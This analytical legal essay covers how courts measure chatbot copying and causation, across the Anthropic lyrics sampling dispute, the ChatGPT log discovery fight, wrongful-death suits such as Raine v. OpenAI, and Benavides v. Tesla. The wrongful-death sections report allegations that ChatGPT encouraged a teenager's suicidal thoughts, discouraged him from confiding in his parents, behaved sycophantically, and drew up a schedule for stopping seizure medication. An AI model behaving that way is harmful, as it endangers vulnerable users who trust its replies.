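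Judge Eumi Lee refused the injunction on 25 March 2025. The publishers argued that losing control over their lyrics would damage their reputation, but Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, reports that their evidence did not satisfy the judge. Anthropic had already agreed in January to maintain guardrails meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. The publishers did not rely on harm from Claude's replies, so they had to prove that training alone was hurting them, although nobody outside the company could observe the training.

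Lee also found that money could compensate for any harm. If a copyright owner can calculate the licence fees she has lost, a court can order the developer to pay them, so the harm is not irreparable. But an owner who can't calculate her loss may struggle to prove that she has one. A publisher might show irreparable harm with evidence of a lasting change, such as songwriters leaving because it can no longer control their work.

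The request was also vague about which songs it covered. MLex's *Anthropic defeats US preliminary injunction motion from music publishers* (2025) quotes Lee as saying that the vagueness "casts a long shadow" over the request.

In the same month, Lee dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for copying by its users, but let the publishers try again. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that it was not enough to allege that unidentified users might prompt Claude for lyrics. The publishers needed evidence of what other people had typed, because their examples came from their own investigators.

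### How many conversations to sample

On the day Lee refused the injunction, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen (2025), who handles discovery in the case, ordered Anthropic to give the publishers a "statistically significant" sample of prompts and replies from a six-month period. She also barred Anthropic from arguing later that the sample was not representative.

The two sides could not agree on its size. Olivia Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, used a standard formula for very large collections. Chen is a data scientist at Anthropic. The formula can be written as:

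n = Z² × (1 − p) ÷ (E² × p)

Here n is the number of records needed, and p is the expected share of records in which a user asks for lyrics. E is the relative margin of error, and Z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Both sides were willing to assume that p was 0.006 per cent, or six in every 100,000 records, but they still disagreed about E.

| Proposal | Records | Relative margin of error | Expected requests for lyrics |
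|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 million | 25% | 60 |
| Publishers | 24.5 million | 5% | 1,470 |
| Court's order | 5 million | about 11.3% | 300 |

With a 25 per cent margin, a sample expected to contain 60 requests would usually contain between 45 and 75. In the *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers argued that this was too imprecise and that a small sample could miss rare but important conversations. Anthropic replied that the publishers had accused it of "massive" infringement by users and were now treating requests for lyrics as very rare.

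At a hearing, both sides' experts accepted that any margin of error from 10 to 25 per cent would be valid. In the *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), van Keulen chose about 11.3 per cent, probably because it gives a round sample of five million records.

The calculation concerns how often users asked for lyrics, but Claude may have refused many of those requests. If it supplied lyrics in one case out of ten, the 300 requests in the sample would have produced about 30 copies, and the margin of error for copies would be about 36 per cent.

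Van Keulen took half the records from the 27 days before the lawsuit and half from the 156 days after it began. This makes it easier to compare the two periods, but an expert can't get the overall rate by pooling the halves. Suppose users asked for lyrics in 0.02 per cent of records before the lawsuit and 0.004 per cent afterwards. The rate in the combined sample would be 0.012 per cent. If only a fifth of Claude's traffic came from the earlier period, the true rate over the six months would be 0.0072 per cent.

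### The citation that Claude garbled

Chen's declaration cited an article in *The American Statistician* to support the 25 per cent margin, but the title and authors in the citation did not match any real article. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm representing Anthropic, explained that one of its lawyers had found a real article and asked Claude to format the citation. Claude gave the correct journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and the firm's manual check missed the mistake.

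Van Keulen called this "a plain and simple AI hallucination". She thought it less serious than inventing a source, but found it hard to see how a person checking the citation could have missed a completely different title. She struck the paragraph that the citation supported, in which Chen had said that statisticians widely accept a 25 per cent margin for rare events. She also counted the mistake against the credibility of the whole declaration.

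The struck paragraph included a calculation that 614,595 records would be enough if one record in 10,000 was a request for lyrics. Anyone can reproduce that calculation with the formula, but Chen needed sources to show which margin of error statisticians consider acceptable, and a judge who isn't a statistician has to be able to trust those sources. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), a law firm's review of such incidents, lists formatting citations among the routine tasks in which AI can introduce errors if nobody checks the result.

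### The prompts that did not work

Anthropic also wanted evidence from the publishers, who had handed over 4,659 records of their investigators' conversations with Claude, but only the ones they relied on. Anthropic argued that the investigators' successes in obtaining lyrics would mean much less if they had taken hundreds of failed attempts. For example, 4,000 successes would be a success rate of 80 per cent in 5,000 attempts, but 1 per cent in 400,000.

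In May 2025 van Keulen refused to make the publishers hand over the rest, because prompts that a lawyer designs for an investigation are work product. This is material prepared for a lawsuit, and the other side usually can't see it. But the publishers later planned to use their results to argue that Claude's guardrails did not work. The *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) reports that in October she held that Anthropic was entitled, in fairness, to know how often the guardrails had worked. The publishers had to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the five-million sample, and how many of those had and had not produced lyrics.

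The two sides then argued about a separate set of about 15,000 records, which Anthropic had found by searching for the songs' titles and lyrics. The publishers objected that figures from this set would be misleading because it was not a random sample. *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that the judge ordered the publishers to disclose the figures anyway.

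Anthropic also needed to separate investigators' requests from those of ordinary users. If investigators typed 150 of the 200 requests for lyrics in a sample, an expert who counted all 200 would make ordinary users' interest in lyrics look four times as great as it was.

### The lyrics case in 2026

The publishers asked for partial summary judgment in March 2026. In *Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they stated that their investigators had obtained exact or nearly exact lyrics from Claude for all 499 songs. A linguistics expert, Robert Leonard, compared Claude's replies with the original lyrics and concluded that Claude had copied them. The publishers cited earlier decisions in which courts treated supplying a work to the owner's investigator as infringement.

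Anthropic asked for summary judgment the next month. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic argued that the person who types the prompt, not the company, makes any copy, and that the publishers' own agents had typed many of the prompts. The night before Anthropic made its request, the publishers had dropped their claims over users' copying.

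The investigators' results can't show how often ordinary customers received the lyrics, and that frequency matters more for market harm. On market harm, Anthropic quoted Universal, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw no sign that "AI royalty dilution is a material issue".

Lee heard the motions on 21 October. She suggested that lyrics mixing several songs might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She had still not ruled when she held another hearing on 30 October. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. This is also a problem for experts, who can't count infringing replies until someone decides whether a mixture of two songs infringes.

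The publishers had filed a second lawsuit in January, seeking $3 billion. On 4 November a judge dismissed that lawsuit's claims over the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. The ruling did not decide the first lawsuit, over the 499 songs.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

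In New York, the news publishers suing OpenAI wanted 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI spent more than two months removing names and other identifying details from the sample, then proposed to run its own search and hand over only the conversations that appeared relevant. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

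OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), it called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever" by a federal trial court. It said the publishers accepted that only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might help them.

The privacy concern is reasonable, because a user who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job at the local school may be easy to recognise even after their name is deleted. Wang thought that removing identifying details, together with a court order restricting who could see the conversations, gave users enough protection. Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

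The publishers expected the logs to support their allegation that ChatGPT reproduces their articles verbatim. They also wanted to see how people used ChatGPT for news. OpenAI expected to show that copying was very rare, which also required counting the conversations without copying. If OpenAI had handed over only 24 matching conversations, the publishers could not have checked whether it had missed others.

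In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The number found depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a separate search of 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. In 59,545 of them, about one in 138, at least 16 words matched the publishers' articles. Only 24 replies met Microsoft's stricter test for longer passages. A 16-word match may be a politician's quotation that dozens of newspapers printed, but a search for long passages can miss an article that the chatbot has lightly reworded.

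The sample may also leave out the conversations that matter most, since a user who gets round a newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT might delete the conversation afterwards. To address this, the terms set in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* provided for two more samples of five million rows each, using the formula from the lyrics case. One came from all the conversation data for a month in spring 2025. The other left out temporary chats and conversations that users had deleted. Comparing the two could show whether deleted conversations contained more copying.

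### What a tiny rate means

Suppose an expert checks n random outputs and finds no copies. If the true rate of copying is p, and the outputs are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still give this result at least 5 per cent of the time is approximately:

p = 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It lets the expert say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below 3/n.

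| Random outputs with no copies | True rate is below | Copies that could still exist in 10 billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6 million |
| 20 million | 0.000015% | 1,500 |

Even if a sample of 5,000 outputs contains no copies, the full set could still contain millions. The rule also requires randomly selected outputs, so an expert could not apply it to the nearly 5,000 records that the music publishers selected from their investigation.

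OpenAI's expert found 24 copies in a sample of 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. At that rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the true number could plausibly be between about 7,700 and 17,900, if the search caught every copy in the sample.

OpenAI can fairly argue that few people would cancel a newspaper subscription over something that happens in one conversation out of 800,000, and a publisher can fairly reply that 12,000 copies still matter, however rare they are. Statutory damages, however, depend on how many different works a defendant infringed, not how many times it copied each one. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the news publishers assert 10.8 million works. Even if every copy were of a different work, the copies would involve about 0.1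 per cent of them.

The low rate also reflects how rarely people ask for articles. If 1,200 of the 20 million conversations included a request for an article, and ChatGPT supplied the article in 24 of those, it would have met 2 per cent of the requests. That percentage would be a better measure of how well the safeguards work than the rate across all conversations, which is more useful for measuring how much reading the chatbot replaces.

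### Questions for the expert

Under Rule 702, the reliability of an expert's analysis of a chatbot's outputs depends partly on whether another expert could repeat it. A search of stored logs is easy to repeat because the text doesn't change. Prompting a live model is harder to repeat, so the expert should record the exact prompt, date, model version and settings, and run each prompt many times.

The expert can also measure how often a log search misses copies. She could hide 1,000 copied passages among ordinary conversations and count how many the search finds. If it finds only half, she would estimate about 48 real copies from 24 detected ones, and the upper limit on the copying rate after a search that finds nothing would double from 3/n to 6/n. False matches matter even more when copies are rare. A program that wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000 would produce about 200 false matches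 in 20 million, far more than the 24 that OpenAI's expert reported, so someone has to read the matches and decide which are real.

Experts should test the version of the model that produced the alleged harm. The sample in the lyrics case ends in March 2024, so it can help show what Claude's users received at the time, but it is little help in deciding whether a current model warrants an injunction. Safeguards also change, so an average over the whole period could hide a sharp drop in copying on the day a filter took effect. The music publishers say Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued, while Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them.

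Finally, the judge should ask whether the other side could check the work. Rule 702 doesn't list equal access as a requirement, but an opposing expert can't find errors in data she hasn't seen. In July 2026 the news publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools for finding their content in its training data and ChatGPT's outputs. If that is true, OpenAI could have quickly run the searches its opponents spent months fighting for.

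Plaintiffs can also withhold the prompts that failed to elicit copying. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Should Anthropic get discovery of Concord Music's investigatory prompts and outputs* (2025) argues that a plaintiff who relies on an investigator's outputs should have to reveal how the investigator got them, and cites Rule 702's requirement of sufficient facts and reliable methods. This seems right if the plaintiff wants to prove how often a model copies, not just that it can.

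### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover a machine's conclusion that a party files without an expert to defend it. For example, an author might submit a printout from Pangram, the AI detector used in the dilution study that Stein barred, as evidence that a rival novel is 80 per cent AI-written. An expert who gave the same opinion would have to show that the method was reliable.

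In August 2025 the federal courts' rule-making committees published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's reliability requirements. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

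The Justice Department's representative was the only member of the drafting committee to vote against publishing the proposed rule. One objection is that existing rules already let judges exclude unreliable machine evidence. Another is that the rule might encourage parties to do without experts, because it describes a way to get a machine's conclusion admitted without one. The other side would then have nobody to cross-examine about the training data or the error rate. Critics also find the exemption unclear, since much ordinary equipment now contains complicated software.

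The rule would probably make little difference to the chat logs, because a publisher who files a chatbot's reply containing its lyrics is offering the reply as the alleged copy, not as a machine's opinion about something else. The rule would matter more if a program searched 20 million conversations and found 24 matches, and a party tried to file that number without an expert.

Rule 707 is not in force. It was published for public comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. On the normal timetable, it could not take effect before 1 December 2027. The judiciary's committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would have to approve it, and Congress could still block it.

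## Raine v. OpenAI: proving that a chatbot caused a death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found months of exchanges with ChatGPT on his phone. In August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Families who sue over a death often already have the important conversations, whereas news publishers spent months fighting for a sample of strangers' conversations with ChatGPT. The two sides in Raine disagree more about whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death than about what it wrote.

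### The complaint and the answer

Matthew and Maria Raine's *Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but the plaintiff must still prove that the defect caused the injury. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their *First Amended Complaint* adds that ChatGPT displaced his ties to his family. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm and told the model not to end such conversations.

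The parents say OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that the company could have stopped the conversations because it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that he had told the chatbot he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

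According to TechSpot, the company also blamed misuse, arguing that Adam broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports.

Each argument in OpenAI's answer challenges a different part of the family's case. Adam might have died without ChatGPT if he was already at high risk, and another suggestion to seek help might have changed nothing if he ignored 100 of them. The misuse defence could also reduce the damages without defeating the claim, because California juries can divide fault. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and assigned 30 per cent of the fault to the user, the company would owe at most $7 million.

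### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An earlier case raised many of the same questions. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders, and Google. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law described his death as the predictable result of the app's manipulation.

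On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) lists wrongful death, negligence and product liability among the surviving claims. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and dropped Google's parent company from the case. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, but Conway answered that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, as Brittain (2025) reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*.

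Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The distinction helped Garcia at that stage but would have made causation harder to prove at trial, because she would have needed evidence that features such as the characters' human manner contributed to her son's death. A jury can't easily separate a character's manner from what it wrote.

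The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it did not test any of this evidence. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope". In January 2026, Garcia and the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. They settled before any jury could decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

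### The suits of 2026

Other families had sued OpenAI by then. Fortune (2025) describes seven suits filed in California on one day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users.

In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with similar cases for joint handling, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product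 liability. Even if that argument succeeds, the families can still claim negligence, and they have to prove causation under either claim.

A related case proceeding separately in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt it in favour of a similar case in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he thought claims over violence against another person could end differently from claims over suicide.

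Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state may be able to prove that a company misled the public without proving that its product caused any particular death, but the families have to prove causation.

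### Does suicide break the chain?

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of proximate cause, so someone whose carelessness had contributed to another person's despair was not liable for the death. Courts made exceptions for hospitals and jails, which have a duty to protect the people in their care. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court also allowed liability where the defendant's negligence had caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse to end his life.

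The California case closest to OpenAI's position may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old man sued the pastors who had counselled him before he died by suicide. The state's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to prevent his death or refer him to a professional. The court distinguished them from hospitals and worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counselling.

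OpenAI could argue that a chatbot that responds to a distressed user and suggests a helpline has done at least as much as the pastors. The Raines would answer that they accuse ChatGPT of making Adam's condition worse, whereas the Nallys mainly accused the pastors of failing to get help. This difference is important, but it also means the Raines have to prove that ChatGPT worsened his condition.

Many courts now ask whether the later act was part of the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. A caretaker who forgets to lock a building can't escape liability for a theft by blaming the thief, because the lock was meant to prevent theft. A developer builds self-harm safeguards because some users will be suicidal. If it builds them badly and a suicidal user dies, it will struggle to argue that the death was unforeseeable.

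OpenAI has a better foreseeability argument when the user gave little sign of danger. In a Florida case over a mass shooting at a university, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company can't easily make that argument about Adam, because its defence depends on ChatGPT having responded to signs of distress more than 100 times.

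### The design or the user's condition

Even if a death was foreseeable, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant caused it. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and it usually isn't if the same harm would have happened without that conduct.

A prior illness does not by itself defeat the claim. Under tort law, a defendant must take the victim as it finds him, so a company can't escape liability by showing that a healthier user would have survived. But the plaintiff must show that this user, with his existing condition, would probably have lived if the company had acted properly.

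For a design claim, the court asks what would have happened if Adam had used a safer ChatGPT, rather than no chatbot at all. The Raines could point to a version that refused to discuss self-harm, ended the conversation or contacted an adult. The alleged change to ChatGPT's instructions in May 2024 may help them, because it would show that OpenAI had already used a different design. If Adam would have died with the safer version too, the defect did not cause his death, even if ChatGPT as a whole contributed to it.

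A worsening illness can also lead to heavier chatbot use, which makes cause and effect hard to tell apart. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. But a manic episode might lead someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot. Comparing the dates of the messages with medical records could help a psychiatrist. If the episode began a week before the long conversations did, the chatbot probably didn't start it, though it may have made it worse or longer.

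### Would a warning or a stopped conversation have helped?

The Raines also claim that OpenAI failed to warn people about ChatGPT's dangers. To win, they would normally have to show that someone would have acted on a warning. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, told reporters that his son would not have used ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. Habib may well be right, but he said this after the death, and a jury would have to decide how much weight to give such a belief.

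It might be easier to show that a warning to parents would have changed the outcome than to show that a warning to a teenager would have. Parents who learn that their child has discussed suicide can talk to him, remove his access to the chatbot and call a doctor. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which is stronger evidence that one more message to him would have failed than that a warning to his parents would have.

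The figure also helps the Raines in one respect, because each of the 100 times the system detected danger was an opportunity to do something other than continue the conversation. They could argue that the repeated failure of the referrals was itself a reason to stop.

If ChatGPT had ended the conversation, Adam might have turned to his parents or opened another chatbot. Some general evidence suggests that interruptions matter, because suicidal crises often pass. Owens, Horrocks and House, in *Fatal and Non-fatal Repetition of Self-harm* (2002), reviewed studies of people treated after harming themselves and found that between 0.5 and 2 per cent died by suicide within a year. But these people had received medical attention, so the figure doesn't show what happens to someone whose only interruption is a chatbot's refusal.

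Experts could rerun the recorded conversation with a stricter safeguard to see what ChatGPT would have written, but this would not show how Adam would have responded.

### From a group's risk to one person's death

In a lawsuit about a drug, the plaintiff would look to studies of other users. Studies of chatbot users could show general causation, which here means that conversations with a chatbot can increase the risk of suicide. A large enough effect could also support specific causation.

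The calculation again uses the relative risk, RR, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable unexposed people:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The table works this out for two sets of invented figures.

| Deaths per 100,000 unexposed people | Deaths per 100,000 exposed people | RR | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 20 | 60 | 3 | 67% |

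With a relative risk (RR) of 1.5, the exposure accounts for 10 of the 30 deaths. This would establish general causation, but a family relying on the formula alone would lose, since there is only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused any given death. With an RR of 3, the exposure accounts for 40 of 60 deaths, and the family would meet the "more likely than not" standard.

The formula is valid only if the two groups are comparable. People often turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or in crisis, so chatbot users could have a higher suicide rate even if the conversations had no effect. Researchers would have to compare people with similar histories of depression, self-harm and isolation.

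The formula also assumes that the person who died resembled the average exposed person in the study. "Exposed" might include both someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe and someone who talked to it about death every night for months. An average over both would be a poor estimate for the second person. A study limited to long conversations about suicide would be more relevant, but finding a comparison group would be harder.

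The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the exposure doesn't save anyone. Suppose 100 people would have died without a chatbot. The chatbot helps 30 of them to survive, but its replies lead 30 other people to their deaths. There are still 100 deaths, so the RR is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even though the chatbot caused 30 per cent of the deaths. This is realistic, because the same product may calm one user and encourage another. An RR of 1 would therefore be weaker evidence for OpenAI than it looks.

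### What researchers have measured

In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The problem is common enough for a developer to foresee, but the estimate can't show whether ChatGPT made these people better or worse, because it includes no comparison with similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

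The number of deaths among users also can't show on its own whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. Worldwide, roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would leave behind conversations about it. Lawyers could therefore find many distressing transcripts whether chatbots lowered the risk of suicide or raised it substantially.

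OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave the desired reply in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77 per cent. The improvement may help a plaintiff show that a safer design was possible. But the test measured the model's replies, and nobody knows how much a better reply reduces a user's risk.

Randomised trials solve the problem of comparison because chance decides who gets the chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Half used Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, for four weeks while the others waited, and the Therabot users' symptoms improved more. A defendant could cite this as evidence that chatbots can help people in distress, but clinicians had helped to build Therabot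 and the research team monitored its messages, protections that ChatGPT users don't have.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial of ordinary use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used it, so this result is a correlation even though it comes from a randomised trial. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show the risk among people who don't.

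*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) reports a survey of about 20,800 people, in which daily users of generative AI had about 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. An expert would be wrong to treat that as an RR of 1.3 and calculate a 23 per cent probability of causation. The survey measured symptoms rather than deaths, and it asked about AI use and mood at the same time, so depression may have led people to use AI more.

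None of these studies gives an RR for suicide, and a trial could hardly measure one because suicide is rare. At 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly the US rate, researchers would need to follow about 168,000 people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubled risk. They also could not ethically assign people to a chatbot design they suspected of causing deaths.

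OpenAI is better placed than anyone to get an estimate without such a trial. When it introduces a new safeguard to some users before others, it could compare the two groups. It can easily count later messages about suicide, but it doesn't normally learn that a user has died. Researchers would have to link accounts to death records to count deaths, and that raises serious privacy problems. They would also need data from several large developers if such deaths were rare enough.

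### What a transcript proves

Families may not need an RR if they have good evidence about the person who died. Courts do not demand population studies before deciding whether a threat or a lie changed someone's behaviour. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to end his life. The trial judge found that he had abandoned the attempt and that she then told him to resume it, which was strong evidence that her words caused him to continue.

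A chatbot transcript could contain a similar moment, for example if a user wrote that he wanted to tell his parents and, after the reply, decided not to. Carter's case shows how the order of messages can support a finding about cause. It doesn't establish that a chatbot's developer would be liable, because Carter was a human who knew what she was urging and the court was deciding criminal guilt.

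Such a record gives the Raines evidence that the copyright plaintiffs lacked. They have the replies Adam received, so they don't have to extract anything from the model or estimate how often it produced a harmful reply. The timestamps show which message came first. The record can also show what he told ChatGPT about his state of mind, which bears on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

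A few quoted messages can mislead a jury, though. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI objected that the original complaint used parts of Adam's chats that needed more context, and gave the court further transcripts under seal. Twenty harmful replies may mean something different in a conversation of 30 messages than in one of several thousand. Both sides' experts should therefore analyse the full record and explain how they chose the passages they rely on.

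Even a complete transcript covers only part of a person's life. If Adam wrote that he had reached out to people and they had not responded, the message shows only that he told ChatGPT this. His family and friends would have to say whether it happened. Psychiatrists sometimes investigate a suicide through a psychological autopsy, interviewing relatives and studying medical records to reconstruct the person's last months. A psychological autopsy could help a jury weigh the chatbot's influence against that of an illness, a bereavement or trouble at school, but it relies on memories that people formed or revised after the death.

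The company also holds some of the relevant records. A user's copy of a conversation doesn't normally include the hidden instructions, the exact model version or the scores that safety software gave each message. Plaintiffs who were never the user have even fewer records. In April 2026 a woman who said her former partner was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her had to ask a San Francisco judge for his logs. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to give them to her lawyers.

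How much a transcript can prove depends on what happened after the last message. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors know that stopping such medication can lead to fatal seizures, so general causation should be relatively easy to prove. The parents would then have to show that she followed the schedule and would not have reduced the medication anyway. Pharmacy records and a pill count could help show that she followed it, and her messages could help show that she would not have reduced the medication without it. In Raine, no comparable physical evidence can show how ChatGPT's messages affected Adam Raine's state of mind.

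## Benavides v. Tesla: what recorded data changes

A car with driver-assistance software can record an accident more fully than a chat transcript records a death. Its computer stores what the sensors detected, what the software commanded and what the driver did with the pedals. A federal jury in Miami had such a record in August 2025, when it found Tesla partly responsible for a death in the Florida Keys. The plaintiffs had nearly gone to trial without the most important file, which Tesla had told them it didn't have.

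### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S at night on a two-lane road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. Autopilot's limit on that road was 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

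McGee immediately told police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign," according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He agreed that driving safely was his job and that he would have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

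Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on roads it was not intended for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

### Sharing the blame

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee was the only cause of the crash. This was a good argument because Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that she would be speculating if she said McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot.

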